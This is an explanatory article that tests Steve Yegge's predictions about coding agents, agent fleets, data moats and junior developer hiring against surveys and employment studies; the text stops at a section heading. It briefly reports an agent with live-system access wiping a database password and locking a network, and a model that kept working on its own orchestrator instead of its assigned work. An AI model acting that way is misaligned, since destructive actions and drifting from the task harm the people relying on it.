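# Steve Yegge's predictions about programmer jobs and the software industry

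## Who is Steve Yegge, and how can his forecasts be tested?

Steve Yegge is an American programmer and essayist who has written about programming languages, productivity and the habits of software companies for about two decades. His best-known essays since March 2023 concern language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can produce code as well as prose. In them he forecast, often with dates, which tools programmers would use, whose jobs would shrink, how the work would change and how much more companies would produce. Enough of the dates have now passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

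Yegge has spent more than thirty years in the industry, nineteen of them at Amazon and Google, according to his speaker biography for ETLS Las Vegas (2025), a conference for technology managers. Many programmers first heard of him in 2011, when his long internal complaint about Google's approach to platforms leaked. The publisher Tim O'Reilly still calls it legendary in *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*. In September 2022 Yegge joined Sourcegraph, a company that sells search tools for very large code bases. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten weeks later, and Sourcegraph began building an AI coding assistant, Cody, which Yegge worked on. In October 2025 he and Gene Kim, founder of the publisher IT Revolution, published the book *Vibe Coding*. The title comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Yegge uses it for any programming in which the AI writes the code.

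### One bug, three kinds of tool

Most of the forecasts depend on the difference between code completion, chat and coding agents, which a small bug fix can illustrate. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more, but charges for delivery on orders of exactly 50 dollars because a line of code tests for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more".

A programmer using code completion opens her IDE (integrated development environment, the editor in which programmers traditionally write and test code), finds the faulty line herself and begins to retype it. The tool saves her some typing by suggesting the rest of the line, which she accepts with a keystroke.

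With chat, she pastes the suspect function and the customer's complaint into a conversation with a language model. The model identifies the wrong comparison and writes a corrected function. She copies that into her editor and runs the tests. One fails because the invoicing code contains the same mistake, so she pastes the error message into the chat and repeats the process. Yegge named this way of working chat-oriented programming, or CHOP, in 2024. The model writes most of the code, but the programmer has to copy all the text between the chat and the editor by hand.

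With a coding agent, she describes the complaint and waits. The agent searches the files, finds the faulty rule in both places, edits them, runs the tests, reads any failure and tries again. It reports back when it has finished or is stuck, and may submit a pull request, a proposed change for her to review. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) defines coding agents by their ability to both write and execute code. Because the agent executes the code, the model gets the results without a person having to copy them over.

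### The essays

Yegge set out his forecasts mainly in five essays.

- *Cheating is all you need* (March 2023). Sourcegraph had an early Cody to show, and many of Yegge's colleagues doubted that language models were of much use. He told programmers that they were sleeping through the biggest change since the World Wide Web.
- *The death of the junior developer* (June 2024). Kim, introducing a talk by Yegge, traced this one to a conversation between them about AI helping senior people more than beginners, and to Yegge's work on a coding assistant. It is a warning to people at the start of their careers.
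- *The death of the stubborn developer* (December 2024). A sequel, which he put on his own Medium page after models had grown able, in his view, to do most of the small tasks in a large project. He extended the warning to anyone who declined to learn chat-oriented programming.
- *Revenge of the junior developer* (March 2025). Yegge had just started using Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. The essay contains his timetable for the tools that would follow chat.
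- *The brute squad* (June 2025). Three months further on, he returned to coding agents and to what working with them involves.

### How he argues, and what he was selling

Yegge relies most on extrapolation. Models have improved fast, so he assumes they will keep improving and asks what programming will look like a few models later. Gergely Orosz (2026), in *Steve Yegge on AI Agents and the Future of Software Engineering*, put the engineer's objection to him: anyone can draw a curve, but nobody knows where it flattens. Yegge answered that people had been saying models had plateaued ever since GPT-3.5, and that GPT-4 and its successors had proved them wrong. He has a point about the models, but he mostly forecasts their effects on things like hiring and product releases. Those effects also depend on people buying the tools, learning them and rearranging their work around them, and we can't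 infer how fast that will happen from how fast models improve.

In the 2023 essay, Yegge also argued from his own experience. Around 2003, two engineers went around Amazon showing a small demo of one program calling another over the web. Yegge and others shrugged it off, but it grew into Amazon's cloud business. He sold his Amazon shares at about that time and says they would later have been worth $130 million. He tells similar stories about web chat and about Kubernetes, the system for running software across many machines. All of these stories are about demos that succeeded, so they don't show how often a promising demo turns into an industry.

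Yegge's own use of AI coding tools provides more recent evidence. Willison (2026) keeps a dated collection of his remarks, including one from 9 March 2025 in which Yegge, after a couple of days with Claude Code, describes it as "ruthless" with old bugs in his code. He also reports accidents. That July, an agent he had given access to his live systems wiped a database password and locked his network. These accounts are first-hand and candid, but they come from one man who has written over a million lines of production code. Yegge (2024) argued in *The Death of the Junior Developer, and Other Lessons Learned* that senior developers gain the most from these tools, and if he is right, his own results are a poor guide to other developers' results.

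Yegge also relies on what friends and customers tell him. In April 2026, after a chat with a friend who had long been a director at Google, he reported that the company's engineers were no further along in adopting AI than those at a tractor maker. He said a fifth were serious users of agents, a fifth refused AI, and the rest used chat-style tools. Willison records that Google's Addy Osmani replied that over 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the post "pure clickbait". Yegge then said that other Google employees had privately backed him up. Osmani's reply does not settle the matter, because he didn't give the total number of engineers and someone who uses an agent once a week may not be a serious user. The private messages do not settle it either, because they are anonymous.

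Sourcegraph employed Yegge when he wrote all five essays, and published at least three of them on its own site. He was open about this, and began *Cheating is All You Need* by warning readers that a product plug and some recruiting were coming. The last part presents the product, Cody. The pitch is hard to separate from the prediction, because he forecast that the winners in AI would be companies with private data to feed the models, and then explained that Sourcegraph had it. IT Revolution's *Steve Yegge* lists his job in 2024 as "Cody Platform Guy". When the essay on junior developers appeared, Willison (2024), in *The Death of the Junior Developer*, called him "hardly an unbiased source of information", though he added that Yegge's anecdotes matched his own observations. Sourcegraph's chief executive, Quinn Slack, told LeadDev that the end of junior developers "as we know it" was certain,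 but this is the same forecast from the same company and should not count as an independent opinion.

Still, his interest does not explain everything he wrote. In March 2025 he said Claude Code made its rivals feel antiquated, and added "yeah, ours too". That remark is somewhat more credible because he was praising a competitor's product over his own employer's. By 2026 his interest had changed. He was promoting the book and Gas Town, his free program for running many coding agents together, and both do better if programmers believe what he says about agents.

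Yegge exaggerates on purpose and says so. In the 2023 essay, he says there are "13 hillion frillion jillion" coding assistants on the market and suggests building products on the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. He then admits, "I mean, I joke, but…". When Orosz asked about his claim that anyone still using an IDE is a bad engineer, Yegge said "you've got to be a little provocative!" and took it back, because he knew engineers better than himself who still used one.

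### What counts as a hit

A fair test of Yegge's forecasts has to exclude only his jokes. A forecast is testable if it includes a date and an outcome that other people can observe. "They will absolutely blow your mind", from the 2023 essay, has neither. A testable forecast is on time if the outcome happened by the date, late if it happened afterwards, wrong if the date has passed and it has not happened, and not yet due if the date is still ahead. Where Yegge speaks of programmers in general and gives no number, more than half of them is a reasonable threshold.

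The wording of Yegge's forecasts has to come from the essays as he published them, because people misremember. In the February 2026 interview, as Orosz printed it, Yegge recalls that he heard rumours of Claude Code at the start of 2025, tried it and was converted. "It was then that I wrote The Death of the Junior Developer", he says. But Willison linked to that essay on 12 July 2024, before Claude Code came out in 2025. Yegge probably meant *Revenge of the junior developer*, which dates from the weeks after he first tried the tool. The mistake affects the scoring, because a forecast about jobs made when programmers were still pasting code into chat windows was a good deal riskier than the same forecast from someone who had watched an agent at work.

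### The forecast of March 2023

Yegge's earliest forecast is a good one to test first. He wrote in early 2023 that some developers still questioned whether ChatGPT could write working code at all. Sourcegraph had asked its staff whether they felt positive, negative or "meh" about language models for coding, and about two thirds chose negative or meh. Yegge suspected that the whole industry felt much the same.

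He answered with a demonstration, asking ChatGPT for a function in Emacs Lisp, the language that programmers use to extend the text editor Emacs. He picked the language because its obscurity made it something of a stress test and because he could run the result on the spot. The function had to open a new window, print the first paragraph of *A Tale of Two Cities* and turn every word containing the letter "i" red. He pasted the code into his editor, and it worked the first time.

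One success at a task of his own choosing is thin evidence, but it was enough for the doubt at hand, which was whether the thing could write working code at all. It did not show that a model could repair a large existing program, and Yegge said as much. The models of the day could take in at most about 100,000 characters at once, which he compared to bringing an index card to an exam on a whole textbook. He had less patience with colleagues who refused to use AI code because they could not trust it. Nobody should trust any code, he replied, including their own, and that is why the profession has reviewers and tests. (He also worked out on the spot that the tools would make programmers five times as productive, a sum with problems of its own.)

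The essay as it stands on Sourcegraph's site ends with the forecast: "Coding assistants are coming. They're imminent. You will use them this year."

The best ongoing measure of how many developers use AI tools is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In June 2023, about three months after the essay, Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) reported that 44 percent of developers used AI tools in their work and another 26 percent planned to soon. The share using them rose to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives 83 percent for 2026. There was no survey at the end of 2023, but if the share climbed evenly between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, it passed one half in the autumn of 2023.

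These figures are approximate. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the respondents are volunteers, recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels, and that the question changed in 2026, so the latest rise, from 79 to 83 percent, may mean little. The survey may also undercount developers who use AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 percent said they now visited the site less for simple questions, and developers who have given it up for AI altogether are the least likely to fill in its survey.

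A bigger difficulty is what Yegge meant by a coding assistant. He described it as a tool inside the IDE that queries the model for the programmer. In the 2023 survey, ChatGPT, which people used in a browser, was by far the most popular tool at 83 percent. GitHub Copilot, which runs in the editor, had 56 percent. If those are shares of the people already using AI tools, only about a quarter of all developers had Copilot that June, so his forecast probably came true late under the strict definition. But Yegge's own demonstration used plain ChatGPT and a lot of pasting, so it seems fair to count ChatGPT too. If ChatGPT counts, the forecast came true on time, but narrowly. It was not very daring, since 44 percent of developers were using AI tools by June.

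He was less accurate about developers' attitudes. In the same June survey, 77 percent of developers viewed AI tools favourably, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that two thirds of the industry was indifferent or hostile. The questions differed and three months had passed, but the likelier explanation is that Sourcegraph's engineers were unusually sceptical. Approval later fell to 60 percent in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), even as use kept rising. Developers did not need to trust the tools to use them. Only 3 percent of those using or planning to use the tools in 2023 highly trusted their accuracy. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most common answer, from 48 percent, was that they trusted the output when they could easily check it, which is how Yegge had told his colleagues to treat all code.

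## Did agents replace chat on his schedule, and do programmers now manage them?

At the end of 2024, Yegge thought it would be years before coding agents mattered. In *The death of the stubborn developer*, he guessed that chat-oriented programming would last at least three years, and quite possibly ten, "given how long it took for assembly language to finally die". Three months later, he expected agents to overtake chat by the end of 2025.

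His doubts came from the history of programming tools. IDEs, high-level languages and cloud computing had each started out small and barely usable, then improved in public over many releases. As far as he could tell, agents had not reached even that first stage, though companies had worked on them for at least eighteen months. The best known, Devin, had appeared in March 2024 to great excitement, but little had been heard of it since. He and his colleagues at Sourcegraph believed that humans would continue to split projects into tasks and combine the results.

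Yegge also reported the opposing view of Idan Gazit, a senior director of research at GitHub Next, the code-hosting company's research group. Gazit objected that a model in a chat window may give the right answer but can't act on it, so the programmer has to do all the copying. He thought tools should do that work, so that ordinary programmers could use AI without learning a difficult new skill. Yegge agreed that the copying was drudgery but didn't expect anyone to get rid of it soon.

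In February 2025 Yegge was still giving a talk on chat programming and planned to call his next book *The CHOP Handbook*. Then he tried Claude Code. In *Revenge of the junior developer*, he argues for agents for much the same reason that Gazit argues against chat, which is that programmers should not have to do the copying and pasting.

The reversal is more consistent than it looks. In December Yegge was waiting for a small, usable product that could improve with each release, and Claude Code was one. He had less evidence for his new timetable. He had used the new agents for about three weeks and had run two at once. He also thanked his boss, Quinn Slack, for "most of these ideas", which Slack had presented a week earlier.

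### The schedule of March 2025

Yegge's chart showed programming as a series of overlapping waves, with agents following chat. After single agents, he expected agent clusters, his term for several coding agents that one programmer runs in parallel. He expected fleets of 100 or more agents to come next, with other agents supervising them. He thought fleets would be fairly easy to build, since software engineers already know how to split up work and run the parts in parallel.

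| Forecast | Date he gave | With six extra months |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | First half of 2025 | End of 2025 |
| Chat a last resort "for many" | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| Agent clusters | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| Job mostly minding agents | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Agent fleets | Early 2026 at the latest | Around September 2026 |
| Hand coding obsolete | Around 2027 | 2027 or 2028 |

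Yegge himself allowed for the extra six months. He wrote that his forecast might be overblown, and that when he argued about it with Claude, Anthropic's model, the response was that it was plausible if he added six months to every estimate.

In June 2024, Yegge wrote in *The death of the junior developer* that models would write practically all source code within a few years. He thought it could happen in 12 to 18 months, between June and December 2025.

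Yegge seldom made clear whether he was predicting that a tool would exist, that a few enthusiasts would use it, or that most programmers would. His prediction that fleets "will be here" could mean any of these. But his forecast about "the new job of 'software engineer'" has to mean most programmers.

### How fast agents spread

The first row of the table earns him little credit, since Claude Code was already out when he wrote. Whether most programmers took up agents is a better test, and there are several sources for that. Stack Overflow asked about agents in its 2025 survey and again in April 2026, for Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*. JetBrains, a company that makes IDEs, surveyed professional developers that summer for JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). The ride-hailing company Uber gave its own figures to Orosz (2026), in *What will the Staff Engineer role look like in 2027 and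 beyond?*

| Source | Date | People | Use of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Mid-2025 | Over 49,000 volunteers | 31% at all, 14% daily |
| Orosz | Early 2026 | Uber's developers | 84% |
| Stack Overflow | April 2026 | 1,100 volunteers | 59% at all, 37% daily |
| JetBrains | May to July 2026 | Over 15,000 professionals, weighted | 90% weekly, 68% daily |
| Stack Overflow | 2026 annual survey | Over 30,000 volunteers | 66% of those who use AI |

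The jump from 59 to 90 percent in about three months is too large to be growth alone. JetBrains asked only people who program for a living and weighted the answers to match the world's developers, while Stack Overflow's volunteers included students and executives. This difference can't explain the whole jump, because only 40 percent of the full-stack developers in Stack Overflow's April survey used agents daily, barely above the average. The definition of an agent probably matters more. JetBrains counted agents "in one form or another", and Uber counts anyone who makes more agent requests than tab completions in the IDE. In Stack Overflow's full 2026 survey, 66 percent of AI users, or about 55 percent of all developers, used agents. By any of these measures, most developers were using agents by mid-2026.

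They were not doing so by Yegge's date. If the share in Stack Overflow's surveys climbed evenly, it passed half early in 2026, which is late but within his six extra months. In other data, too, much of the growth came after the third quarter of 2025. In JetBrains' earlier surveys, the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 3 percent in the spring of 2025 to 18 percent in January 2026, and to 39 percent by the summer. At Uber, the share rose from 32 percent to 63 percent between December and February.

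But chat did not become a last resort. In the full 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 63 percent of AI users still used chatbots, nearly as many as used agents. Some of them were surely asking questions rather than pasting code back and forth, but the survey doesn't separate the two. There is better evidence that agents displaced the older tools in the share of people who used AI but neither used agents nor planned to, which fell from 37 percent in 2025 to 16 percent in April 2026. The two samples don't match perfectly, since the share using no AI at all rose from 14 to 21 percent. Yegge's March forecast was therefore too fast, but much closer than his December one, which had given chat at least three more years as the most advanced way of working. It lost that place in little more than a year.

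### How much of the code do models write?

The best evidence on the forecast that models would write practically all code is the share of code that developers attribute to AI, since a programmer can use an agent every day and still write most of her code. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that web developers attributed 28 percent of their code to AI in 2025 and 56 percent in 2026, in a survey that drew 7,258 responses in its second year. The organisers warn that people who already use AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it (reprinted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

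JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey that was not only about AI. Professional developers said that agents wrote, on average, about 47 percent of their code outright. They wrote another 38 percent with some AI help and 27 percent entirely by hand. (The total exceeds 100 because people chose from ranges.) Among those who work mainly in JavaScript or TypeScript, the main languages of the web, the agents' share was 54 to 55 percent, very close to the web survey's figure. So the bias the organisers worried about may be small.

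Developers varied widely around these averages. Only about 22 percent had agents write more than four fifths of their code. That share was between 32 and 35 percent in East Asia and about 16 percent in Europe. JetBrains classed another 23 percent of developers as manual coders, who still wrote about three quarters of their code by hand.

Some companies are further along. Uber reported that AI generated 65 to 72 percent of the code written in its IDE-based tools, and it counts all code from command-line agents such as Claude Code as AI-generated. An earlier company-wide figure of 31 percent resulted from a bug in one of the tools, so even a company's own count needs some caution. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, in a securities filing, had put Claude's share of its September code contributions at over 90 percent. That is close to Yegge's "practically all", but Anthropic makes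 the model, employs people who are unusually keen on it and has a strong incentive to publicise the figure.

His 12-to-18-month forecast was wrong, though he had said only that he could see it happening. His main forecast of "a few years" is not yet due. If a few means three, it comes due in mid-2027, about when he expected hand coding to become obsolete. Another doubling like the past year's would bring web developers to that point. C and C++ programmers, who still write 38 percent of their code by hand, look much less likely to reach it.

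### A programmer with agents for staff

Yegge also predicted what programmers would do once they stopped writing code, and drew it as an organisation chart for the financial year 2026, the "FY26 Org Chart". An ordinary programmer usually sits at the bottom of such a chart. In Yegge's version she has several manager agents under her, each with its own group of coding agents. One group might work through old bugs while another builds new features and a third moves a large system to new technology. The manager agents detect when a coding agent has finished, got stuck or gone astray, and bring in the programmer only for problems they can't solve. At the time, Yegge was doing that checking himself for his two agents.

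Yegge (2026) says in *The Future of Coding Agents* that he was running five to ten agents at once by August 2025. Clusters were possible on his schedule, then, at least for an enthusiast willing to manage them by hand. They were still unusual the following April, when Stack Overflow found that 69 percent worked with a single agent, 17 percent used several specialised agents, and 16 percent used agents that overlapped or coordinated. If those are shares of the people who use agents, about one in ten of all respondents had coordinated agents. A programmer with six separate Claude Code windows open might have answered "single agent", so clusters may be more common than this, but the org chart needs agents that coordinate.

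Most programmers also watch their agents more closely than the chart implies. In the same survey, 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60 percent blocked them from making system changes without approval. Stack Overflow's April survey supports a picture of a programmer supervising one agent and checking what it does. This is more modest than the claim by the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, published with its 2026 results, that with AI "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents".

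Yegge had called this work "agent babysitting", and said that by the end of 2025 a software engineer's job would involve a lot of it and little direct coding. "Babysitting" describes what agent users do today well. But the date was wrong, since only 14 percent of developers used agents daily in mid-2025 and only 18 percent used Claude Code at work the following January. Whether the prediction came true by mid-2026, with his extra six months, depends on what counts as direct coding. JetBrains found that by then over half of professional developers wrote less than a fifth of their code without AI. If typing code with an AI's help still counts as direct coding, only the 31 percent whom JetBrains calls agentic coders clearly fit his description.

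Yegge's own estimate of adoption is lower still. In January 2026 he published a scale of eight levels of developer. At level 1 the programmer uses no AI, up to level 4 she gives it increasing freedom inside her IDE, and at level 5 she stops opening the IDE. Beyond that she runs several agents in parallel, and at level 8 she builds her own software to control them. In March he estimated that 70 percent of engineers were still at the basic levels, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *From IDEs to AI Agents with Steve Yegge* (2026). In one listener's notes on the episode, the basic levels are 1 and 2. His estimate may be compatible with the much higher adoption reported in surveys, because a programmer can use an agent in her IDE every day and still be low on his scale.

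His estimate is hard to reconcile with his view of his own record. In a talk that spring, *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode*, Yegge (2026) said that everything had happened "exactly on the schedule that I predicted". He also complained that things were "going really slow" and that most engineers were still stuck with Cursor, Copilot and chat. Both statements can be true only if the schedule applied to the most advanced users, but his forecast about the job of a software engineer was not limited to them.

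### Gas Town and Wheelhouse

Yegge was one of those advanced users, and he tried to build a fleet himself. In August 2025 he began writing orchestrators, programs that start agents, hand out tasks and keep track of the results. His first two were meant to make agents better. He began the third in November, after leaving Sourcegraph, and this time he gave up on quality and aimed for quantity. He rewrote it in the last two weeks of December and released it as Gas Town on 1 January 2026. Today in Tabs' *All Gas Town, No Brakes Town* (2026) quotes the launch post, which offers help with "the tedium of running lots of Claude Code instances".

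As Yegge had forecast, a tool for running large groups of agents under other agents existed by early 2026, because he had built one himself. Three days after the launch, he admitted that it needed "a lot of manual steering and course-correction". He expected it to run smoothly by the end of the year even if he did no more work on it, mostly because the models would get smarter.

Nearly the opposite happened. Yegge (2026) writes in *The Shape of Things to Come* that Gas Town worked brilliantly with Anthropic's Claude Opus models up to version 4.6, but that version 4.7 kept finding "just two more things" to fix in Gas Town itself and never got round to other work. By August Gas Town had "effectively burned down", and he had only ever used it to build itself. But in the spring talk he described large companies running it on big batches of work where mistakes were acceptable, and an old colleague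 using it to connect the devices in his house. Gas Town still failed as a trial of whether a fleet of agents could take over Yegge's own programming. He had not allowed for this kind of failure in his forecasts, since he generally assumes that a newer model will make the tools built on it work better.

On 24 April 2026 Yegge announced Gas City, the official successor to Gas Town, as a complete rewrite. It is a kit of parts from which companies can assemble their own groups of agents. That spring he said that the software to control fleets of such groups did not exist yet. By August he had given up on reusable orchestrators and was using Wheelhouse, a closed-source one he had made only for himself, to work on his thirty-year-old online game, Wyvern. He reports that Wheelhouse runs many more agents than Gas Town did and keeps them far better organised, but outsiders cannot check this.

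Yegge cited this as proof of the March 2025 forecast, writing "It's all going exactly on schedule" because he was running fleets and budgets were soaring. A few lines earlier, he had written that he was working about twelve months in the future. If so, other programmers will not have fleets until around August 2027, more than a year after "early 2026 at the latest" and well past his allowance. Products for ordinary users are also at an early stage. Air, the JetBrains program for combining several coding agents, was still in preview in August 2026. Fleets arrived on time as an experiment, but they are far from common practice.

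### The data moat

Yegge's 2023 forecast about the winners in AI also applies to the companies that would supply these agents. He predicted that the winners would be companies with private data, which he called a "data moat". This made sense while models could read only a little of a program at once, because a company like Sourcegraph could find the right part for them.

The market for coding tools has moved in the opposite direction. The model makers' own agents have done best. By mid-2026, 39 percent of professional developers used Claude Code and 16 percent used OpenAI's Codex, up from 3 percent in January. GitHub's Copilot fell from 29 to 21 percent in a year, even though GitHub stores an enormous amount of private code. These figures come from JetBrains, which has no obvious reason to overstate its rivals' use, since it sells competing products used by about 9 percent of developers.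 In Stack Overflow's April survey, about 1 percent of respondents had used Sourcegraph's Cody.

This is probably partly because coding agents search the files themselves, so they often don't need a specialist company's index. Better models and the model makers' marketing probably helped too, and we can't separate these causes using the adoption figures. The forecast has failed so far in the market Yegge knew best, but it had no date and covered AI companies in general, so it is too early to call it wrong everywhere. He no longer seems to believe it. In early 2026 he told O'Reilly that "companies don't have an advantage anymore" and that success would come down to taste.

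## Which programmers did he expect to lose work, and what does hiring show?

Supervising agents mostly means splitting up projects and judging the results, which companies usually ask experienced programmers to do. In June 2024, before he had any agents to supervise, Yegge warned in *The death of the junior developer* that it was "a bad year to be a junior anything". He later decided that the people in danger were those who refused AI, and later still that most of those people were seniors. The hiring data fit his warning to juniors far better than his warning to seniors.

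### The task graph

Yegge explained his reasoning most clearly in December 2024, in *The death of the stubborn developer*, which Sourcegraph also published. Every sizeable project has what he calls a task graph, a set of tasks linked by their dependencies. Suppose the online shop wants to sell gift cards. A developer has to write a function that generates card numbers, a box where customers enter them, an email that delivers the card, and tests for each. Yegge calls these leaf tasks. They are small and self-contained, so teams often give them to junior developers.

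Somebody also has to decide how to handle returns of orders paid for partly with a gift card, work out how to change the payment system without closing the shop, and make the finished pieces work together. These interior tasks take planning and coordination and usually go to senior programmers.

Yegge thought models had been able to do most leaf tasks, even in large projects, and some interior tasks since about May 2024. He compared this to 3D-printing all the parts of a car, which someone still has to assemble. The senior developer on the gift-card project can now ask a model for the pieces, and has little left to give a junior. The junior loses the work and the chance to learn about payments and refunds by writing the box for card numbers. Yegge drew a parallel from Matt Beane, who studies how people learn skilled work and had described the same break in the path from junior to senior among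 surgeons after surgical robots arrived.

Yegge had already reported something similar from a law firm, where senior associates wrote the prompts and checked the results. The models did so much of the junior associates' work that the firm needed few of them. In his Las Vegas talk that year, Yegge compared the senior programmer to a cook promoted to master chef, with robots to do the preparation, and said a bad cook with the same robots would only make "a big bad meal".

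The argument's weakness is that it covers only one project at a time. If gift cards become cheap to build, the shop may also build a loyalty scheme and a wish list, and need more people to plan them. Companies that run short of senior programmers may then have to train some.

### From juniors to refusers to seniors

By December 2024 Yegge thought "junior" had been the wrong word. He had talked to one company where the juniors used chat-oriented programming and the seniors dismissed it as a gimmick, and to another where the seniors used it and the juniors refused because they feared for their jobs. He concluded that anyone who did not make chat their main way of programming was being left behind.

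In March 2025 Yegge shifted his focus to senior developers, reporting that many had barely tried AI while juniors were mostly quicker to take it up. One senior had sent his director a PDF arguing that the company should abandon it. Juniors were also cheaper, so Yegge expected a company that had to cut staff to keep them rather than seniors. But earlier in the same essay he had said a coding agent was worth roughly one extra junior developer and cost about ten dollars an hour. A company that believed this would have little reason to hire a junior unless that person could run several agents, as Yegge presumably expected juniors to do.

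He was also optimistic about employment overall, predicting "Lots of jobs", though not ones that involve writing code by hand. He thought hiring was flat only because companies did not yet know what to do.

| Date | Forecast | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Juniors lose work | Employment falls for young programmers and holds up for older ones |
| December 2024 | Refusers lose work | A gap between users and non-users of AI, at any age |
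| March 2025 | Reluctant seniors lose work, juniors gain | Employment falls for older programmers and holds up for young ones |
| March 2025 | "Lots of jobs" | Total employment and vacancies rise |

No single result could confirm all four, since the June 2024 and March 2025 forecasts predict opposite patterns by age.

### What happened to young programmers

The most recent evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million of those workers each month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compared employment in each group since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

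Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

These figures cover every exposed occupation, including customer service. For software developers alone, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* showed in July 2026 that employment had fallen sharply at ages 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown for everyone older. Age is an imperfect measure of seniority, since some beginners are older, but the pattern matches Yegge's June 2024 prediction and is roughly the reverse of his March 2025 prediction.

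His March 2025 essay is a little more accurate about who keeps a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. They also found that young people left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before, so companies were keeping the juniors they had.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Tech Times' *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software listings had risen 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen 20 percent. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, described a "bloodbath" for recent computer science graduates in New York City's entry-level postings. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) also found a difficult market for new graduates. Advertisements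 are weaker evidence than payrolls because employers don't fill every job they post. Still, the rise in listings and the growth among older developers give some support to Yegge's forecast of "Lots of jobs", mostly for people who already have experience. That forecast is easy to satisfy, though, because he gave no number.

His December 2024 forecast is the hardest to check, since none of these records show whether a programmer uses AI.

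### Does AI explain it?

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for the effect inside companies in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. Their May 2026 version uses the résumés of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at those firms moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall behind in early 2023 and was about 9 percent behind after six quarters, while senior employment showed no break. The adopters' advertisements for juniors also dropped tasks that AI could do, which is close to what the task graph would predict.

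Yegge dated the models' ability to do leaf tasks to May 2024, but junior employment at these firms had been falling for more than a year by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger also find the early start surprising. They suggest that firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and that the decline could be temporary if those firms expected too much. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that once they controlled for each firm's overall changes in employment, the drop in their data became significant only in 2024, which fits Yegge's date much better. But in August, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they warned that these firm-level estimates had become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

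Other researchers have found little or no effect. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, but earnings and hours had not changed. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, including in early-career jobs. This conflicts with the American results. The Danish study covers chatbots, and two years may be too short to show the effect of agents, but the American decline also began before agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several groups in the United States, including Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, as finding no widespread job losses in exposed occupations. That is consistent with a large fall in employment among workers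 aged 22 to 25, because they make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample and their losses hardly change the total.

Yegge himself also offered interest rates as an explanation for weak hiring. In the Las Vegas talk, he showed software jobs climbing while rates were near zero and falling after they rose in March 2022. Frank and colleagues (2026) also found that AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to rates, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed young workers barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percent. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on software. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors at firms adopting AI respond differently to changes in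 monetary policy.

Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed that rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

A change in US tax law is a third possible cause. Since 2022, companies had been unable to deduct the cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent it, which made programmers more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because their results hold when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. That is good evidence for their general finding, but it doesn't explain why programmers' jobs fell, because it excludes programmers. The age pattern is more useful, because a tax on all software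 development should hurt senior programmers too, although a company short of money may well stop hiring beginners first.

The payroll result has two other weaknesses. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the gap, from about 18 to 9 percent. This could mean that graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or that AI is best at what people learn in college. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also only about 2 percent in the government's American Community Survey, compared with 13 percent in the payroll data.

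Yegge was right that junior programmers would struggle. AI is probably part of the reason, but how much it contributed is unknown for programmers in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves attribute the fall in employment among young developers to "various factors".

### Cutting staff to pay for tokens

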